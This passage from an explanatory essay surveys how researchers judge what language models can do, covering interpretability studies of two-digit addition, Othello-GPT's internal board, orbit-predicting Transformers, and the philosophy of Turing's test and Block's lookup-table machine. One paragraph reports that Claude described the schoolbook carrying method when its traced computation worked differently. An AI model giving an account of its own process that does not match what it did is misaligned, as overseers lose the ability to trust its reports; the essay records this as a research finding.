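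One path estimates the total, so a number near 36 and a number near 60 give about 92. The other path works out the last digit exactly. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature in this path that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. If the estimate of 92 is off by no more than five, 95 is the only number that fits both paths. The model gets the tens digit right without a separate step for carrying the 1.

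The last-digit path resembles a stored table, but it covers only pairs of digits, so it needs 100 entries instead of 10,000 and works for pairs of numbers the model has never seen. The researchers also found the feature for 6 and 9 active outside written sums, when the model predicted the year in a journal citation. A journal that publishes one volume a year from 1960, for example, reaches volume 36 in 1995. A benchmark of arithmetic questions could not have shown that the model uses the same feature for both tasks.

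When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. This method is correct, but it doesn't match the paths they had traced, probably because the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but learned to calculate by predicting the answers, and nothing in that training required the two to agree. The researchers found this mismatch in an answer Claude gave without any written working. A model that writes out the column addition first can use the written digits to find the answer.

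Lindsey and colleagues do not say what share of Claude's additions the two paths explain. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their trace of 36 + 59 is a well-studied example, not a complete account of how the model adds.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

The accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. If a neuron's input rises and falls with a period of 10 as the sum increases, and the neuron responds only near the peaks, it will respond to every tenth sum, such as 85, 95 and 105. Nikankin and colleagues could label it a heuristic for sums that end in 5. A neuron whose input has a period of 100 would look like a heuristic for a range of sums. The same neurons could therefore fit both descriptions. Claude's two paths also combine an exact last digit with a rough size.

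The interpretability company Goodfire describes another addition module that splits a sum in this way. For 6 + 8, the module computes that the answer is 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10, each on its own circle, and combines the results.

Researchers still disagree about how far the parts form one method. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an ordered procedure that builds a representation of the sum and then reads it. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, and consider the circular patterns only part of it. Both groups may be right about the model they studied most closely. The helix for the sum explained less of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's, although Llama was by far the most accurate of the three models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. They think Llama probably uses modified algorithms.

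When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. The helix may explain this, because numbers 10 apart, such as 85 and 95, occupy the same positions on the circles of 2, 5 and 10. Only the circle of 100 and the line distinguish them. A model with Claude's two paths would make the same kind of mistake if it misjudged the size of the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark came up with this explanation after seeing the errors, so it wasn't a prediction. But they did test a rival explanation, that GPT-J fails to carry. If that were the cause, answers that were 10 too low should have been especially common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, but they were not.

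The heuristics explained failures less well. On average, the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong activated more heuristic neurons than the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected them to activate too few. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong. Knowing the heuristics helped predict the effects of disabling them, but was much less useful for predicting which problems the intact model would fail.

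Accuracy scores already predicted performance on ordinary two-digit sums well, but neither they nor the internal studies guarantee that a model can add longer numbers. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so finding a helix for two-digit numbers isn't enough to conclude that the same method works for longer ones.

### A game board inside a network

A model that predicts a sequence, such as the moves of a game, might need to keep track of the situation that produced the sequence. Researchers call an internal representation of that situation a world model.

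Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for an internal representation of the board in Othello-GPT, a Transformer they trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, which changes its colour. They gave the network only the names of squares, such as F5 and D6, and never the board or the rules.

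After the network was trained on about 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. It also did well on games with an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training data. Memorising games therefore couldn't explain the score, but the network might have used statistical patterns in the lists of moves without representing the board.

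The researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations. A probe made from a small neural network got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe did far worse on an untrained copy of the model. The researchers also altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. This is strong evidence that the model uses its internal representation of the board to choose moves. It also confirmed a prediction about situations that no list of legal moves could test.

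Linear probes had failed to read the discs' colours, with error rates over 20%, so the network's representation seemed complicated. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc therefore switches between "mine" and "theirs" after every move, so no fixed direction represents "black". Linear probes trained for "mine" and "theirs" worked, and adding or subtracting their directions changed the predicted moves.

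A world model can itself consist of many partial rules. Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which found that the network predicts legal moves with many separate heuristics. Rules about particular squares could together produce an accurate board inside the network, so finding a board there is consistent with this result. The board also doesn't imply skill at the game, because Othello-GPT learned from random legal moves and its training didn't favor winning ones.

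### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts well can use what it has learned on a related task. They trained a Transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions on new systems were almost perfect. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force acting on the planets. According to Newton's law, that force is

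F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics from the orbits should need few examples to predict the forces. Instead, its predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them was a strange expression that didn't resemble Newton's law. The formula also changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

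The orbit score thus predicted success on additional orbits but not on forces. The study measured which new tasks the network could learn easily and used that as evidence about what its representations contain. It didn't locate a mechanism inside the network.

One reply is that predicting orbits doesn't require forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network that sees enough of an orbit could extend the ellipse. In that case, the network has learned a regularity that is sufficient for its training task, and the force test measures something the task never required. This explains the failure and is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' objection to inferring Newtonian mechanics from accurate orbits.

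Another reply is that the failure depends on the network's training. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a Transformer learned to fit ellipses when it predicted positions as continuous numbers and trained on slightly noisy orbits. When the researchers also limited its attention to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole ellipse, and its activations came to represent forces. The original result therefore doesn't show that Transformers can't learn Newtonian mechanics. But all these networks could predict orbits, so the newer result supports the view that researchers can't tell from a good orbit score what a network has learned.

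The Othello and orbit results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Editing the board representation inside Othello-GPT tested whether the network uses it for the task it was trained on. The force experiment tested whether another network could use its knowledge of orbits for a new task. Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to networks trained on Othello and found that they tended to confuse different boards when the same next moves were legal on both. Telling such boards apart does little to help a network that only predicts legal moves, even if the difference would matter to a player.

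### From small networks to Claude Sonnet 4.5

All of this evidence about world models comes from small networks that do one narrow task. Gurnee and colleagues combined the two approaches in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger commercial model. They swapped its representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" and checked the effect on several tasks.

A correct answer about the passage's language would not have shown that Claude could keep writing in Spanish without that representation. An evaluator who saw only the changed answers might have wrongly predicted that the continuation would also switch to French.

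The same researchers found a 9 in Claude's activations while it silently calculated 3² − 2. This makes a two-step calculation more likely than direct recall of 7. Replacing the represented 9 with 16 could test this further. If Claude subtracts 2 from the represented number, its answer should change to 14.

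## Must a model work as people do to be competent?

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with an exact last digit, which isn't how schools teach addition. People who care only about the answers would still say that it can add such numbers, but those who think adding means following steps like ours would disagree. Philosophers had this argument about machines long before language models existed.

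### Turing's test

In 1950 Alan Turing asked whether machines can think, then proposed a test to replace the question. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in other rooms and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't, the machine passes, no matter how it produced its replies. Turing was willing to treat passing as sufficient for intelligence but didn't claim it was necessary.

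In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that we can't check this in other people either. But Konigsberg (2026) points out in *Beyond Behavior* that we judge other people by more than their behaviour, because we also know that they have nervous systems like ours, grew up much as we did and share our evolutionary history. We lack this background knowledge for a machine, so its behaviour is still some evidence of thought, but weaker evidence than a person's.

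Judges are also easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program might print a question about what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

### Block's table of conversations

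In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block removed the judge from the definition of conversational intelligence, redefining it as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence.

People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular aunt would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After each further remark from the judge, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply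 in advance.

Block compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant but aren't evidence of the player's own skill. Block concludes that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation while only one of them is intelligent. If so, intelligence can't consist of behaviour.

His view doesn't require an intelligent being to think as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work very differently. Calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument requires only that at least one kind of process, such as looking up stored conversations, is not intelligent.

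*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that we should judge Block's machine by its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Block had already argued that an inability to discuss this week's news wouldn't show that the machine lacks intelligence, because an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss it either. A critic who wants to rely on behaviour alone therefore has to find a failure that no intelligent speaker would share.

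### Could the table exist?

Block calculates how large the table would be by assuming, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

A smaller version of the table stores one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. If the judge contributes 50 of the 100 sentences, it still needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ complete branches. A table with 10⁸⁰ branches, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, would cover only one in 10⁶⁷⁰ of them.

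Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. That is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible behaviour, but it doesn't help explain why a real model answers well, since a process that can't physically exist can't be the explanation. If testers choose their questions freely and keep asking follow-ups that depend on earlier answers, sustained success is very strong evidence that the model isn't using a complete table of stored answers.

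The size argument is weaker evidence against a mixture of stored answers and shortcuts. Most questions people ask resemble earlier ones, so a model could do well without storing an answer to every possible question. Block suggests that a relatively small set of stored conversations, plus some of Weizenbaum's tricks, might do as well as most people, who also get bored and lose track of the conversation. For a narrow task, even a complete table can be tiny, such as one listing the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The size argument therefore supports inferences from open-ended conversation much better than inferences from a short, closed test.

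One could also add the size argument to the definition by requiring an intelligent system to avoid an explosion in the resources it needs. Block points out that the definition would then no longer be purely behavioural, because it would set a condition on the process. Behaviour can still be evidence about process, even if it doesn't define intelligence.

### Is AI evaluation repeating psychology's mistake?

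Konigsberg argues that AI researchers have inherited Turing's view of evidence without noticing, much as psychologists once accepted behaviourism. From John Watson's manifesto of 1913 until the late 1950s, the dominant approach in academic psychology treated only observable behaviour as scientific evidence. Behaviourists ran careful experiments, but they couldn't explain why a child says "goed", a word adults don't use. The natural explanation is that the child has learned a rule and applied it too widely, but behaviourists didn't accept explanations that relied on rules in the head.

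According to Konigsberg, benchmarks have the same limitation, because an evaluator who sees only the output can't tell which mechanism produced it. He concludes that better benchmarks within the same framework can't solve the problem.

The history of psychology suggests that behavioural experiments can provide evidence about internal processes. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature called a "wug", then a picture of two. The children said "wugs", a word they couldn't have memorised. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same block figure at different angles. Response times rose by about one second for every 60 degrees of difference, as if people were turning the figure in their minds at a steady speed. If they had been comparing lists of features, the angle should have made little difference. Both experiments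 measured only behaviour, but psychologists had become willing to propose internal processes and design tests on which those processes would give different results.

Konigsberg's remedies include similar tests for language models, such as adding irrelevant details to a problem or checking whether a skill transfers to another subject. The evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs in these tests, although he describes them as going beyond the behavioural framework. HANS is also a benchmark, and models with almost the same scores on MNLI differed widely on it.

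He is right about benchmarks that only count correct answers on items that many strategies could solve, and right that no behavioural test can narrow the possible mechanisms to one. But the problem remains when researchers look inside a network. Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that passed the causal tests for the same small network. Better benchmarks can still rule out particular mechanisms, which is enough for many purposes.

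For such a benchmark, Konigsberg suggests comparing problems that have a familiar structure and new content with problems that have a new structure and familiar content. He expects a model that reasons to do well on the first kind and a model that memorises to do well on the second. The second prediction is doubtful, because a model that recalls the answer to the familiar problem will be wrong if the new structure changes the answer. A model that fails both kinds may have memorised answers, or it may just be weak at the task.

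### Mechanistic chauvinism

Block notes that Turing wanted a definition of intelligence that applied to people and machines alike. Millière and Rathkopf think many critics of language models apply a less even-handed standard. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the tendency to treat any substantial difference from the human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality, even when the model does as well as people or better.

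One alternative to requiring humanlike processes is to ask how general and flexible the model's computations are. A network that adds by rotating points around circles could be competent at addition, although no person adds that way. A model such as GPT-J could still fall short by this criterion, because its method for adding two-digit numbers may not work for longer ones.

Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers have to start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. One objection is that human cognition is the only sensible standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from text people wrote. But if the definition of reasoning included how brains physically carry it out, no experiment could ever show that a computer reasons. Millière and Rathkopf also warn of the opposite mistake, in which researchers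 looking for a human-like mechanism may find something that resembles it in a large network, even though it contributes little to what the network does.

The criterion of generality rules out a table of sums, but it doesn't clearly rule out Block's machine, which stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in an hour. A defender of the criterion could say that the machine isn't flexible because it can't continue past its last stored sentence. But Block points out that people can't converse forever either, so the defender would need to explain why the machine's limit is different. Anyone who agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent probably has to say which processes count as intelligent, and not only how much they can handle. Block suggests that they need a certain "richness", but admits that he can't say much more about what that is.

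### What would the model do if it tried?

Another approach requires much less knowledge of mechanisms. Since the early twentieth century, some philosophers have held that being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Others have since adapted this idea to language models, proposing that a model has an ability if, in at least some testing conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

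Here, a model counts as "trying" to add if that is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has intentions. Evaluators can test this by changing the question. The answer should change if they replace 23 + 34 with 24 + 34, but not if they write "plus" instead of the symbol. A model told to reply 57 to everything would answer 23 + 34 correctly, but it wouldn't be trying to add, because it would also reply 57 to 24 + 34.

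The account separates a model's ability from its willingness. Suppose evaluators ask a model to translate 100 chemistry texts. It refuses 60 and translates 38 of the other 40 correctly. Its score is 38%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may likewise make it try less often without removing the skill. The account also implies that a fair comparison should test each model under the conditions that suit it best, as long as those conditions don't reveal the answers.

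However, excluding non-attempts can make a model look more competent than it is. The 40 texts it translated may have been the easiest. Or a model might solve a word problem but get it wrong when someone adds an irrelevant clause. The evaluator might discard the wrong answer as a non-attempt because something irrelevant changed it, which would leave the failure out of the results. Evaluators should therefore report how many answers they discard and why.

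Some cases are hard for the account. If training made a model refuse a request under all possible conditions, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, although many would say it had lost the ability. Block's machine would also pass the test for trying, because its replies change when the meaning of a question changes and can stay the same when only the wording does. Proponents of the account accept that behavioural tests can't separate abilities that always produce the same behaviour, and that in such cases researchers may need to intervene on the model's internal representations.

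### Matching the evidence to the purpose

A company choosing a tool needs the least evidence about how a model works internally. If it wants a model to sort customer emails, it can test the model on a random sample of recent emails, using the same harness it will use in practice. It doesn't matter if the model sorts them differently from a person, or even relies on memorised phrases, as long as future emails are similar. The company needs to notice when they stop being similar, for instance by regularly checking a new sample.

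To predict how a model will behave in new conditions, evaluators need some knowledge of its strategy, whether or not that strategy is human-like. A diagnostic system that works out what symptoms mean in combination may cope with a combination that nobody has recorded, while one that matches patients to past cases may not. To find out which strategy a system uses, evaluators need cases where the two would give different diagnoses. If they have access to the weights, they can also change the representation of one symptom and check whether the diagnosis changes as predicted. Assuming a human-like process can make predictions worse. For example, someone who assumed that GPT-J adds numbers as people do would expect it to make mistakes by forgetting to carry, which it doesn't seem to do.

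A language model does need to resemble people if linguists use it to study human language. Millière distinguishes between models of language use, models of the competence behind it and models of language acquisition, each of which calls for different evidence. The same sentences should be hard for a model of language use as for people. For a model of competence, researchers also need to intervene on the network to find which grammatical distinctions it uses, then compare these with what is known about people.

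If a model is meant to explain how children acquire language, its training also matters. In 1997 Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais argued that a statistical method could learn word meanings from text about as fast as children's vocabularies grow, and took this as evidence against theories that rely heavily on innate knowledge. Such a result can show that a general learning method is enough for a task, but not that children use it. The comparison is informative only if the model learns from an amount and kind of language that a child could plausibly encounter. A chatbot trained on much of the web doesn't meet that condition, however good its grammar is.

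Attributing understanding is the hardest case, because people disagree about what would count as evidence. Sustained conversation is enough by Turing's criterion, but someone who agrees with Block also needs to rule out processes such as looking up stored replies. Konigsberg separates understanding from both solving problems and reasoning about them. He wants evidence of how a system relates to the meaning of what it processes, though he isn't sure current methods can provide it.

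Researchers can still test narrower claims that bear on understanding. For example, the experiments on Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board are good evidence that the network keeps track of the game and uses that information. Further experiments on the network can't settle whether this amounts to understanding Othello until somebody specifies what else understanding requires.
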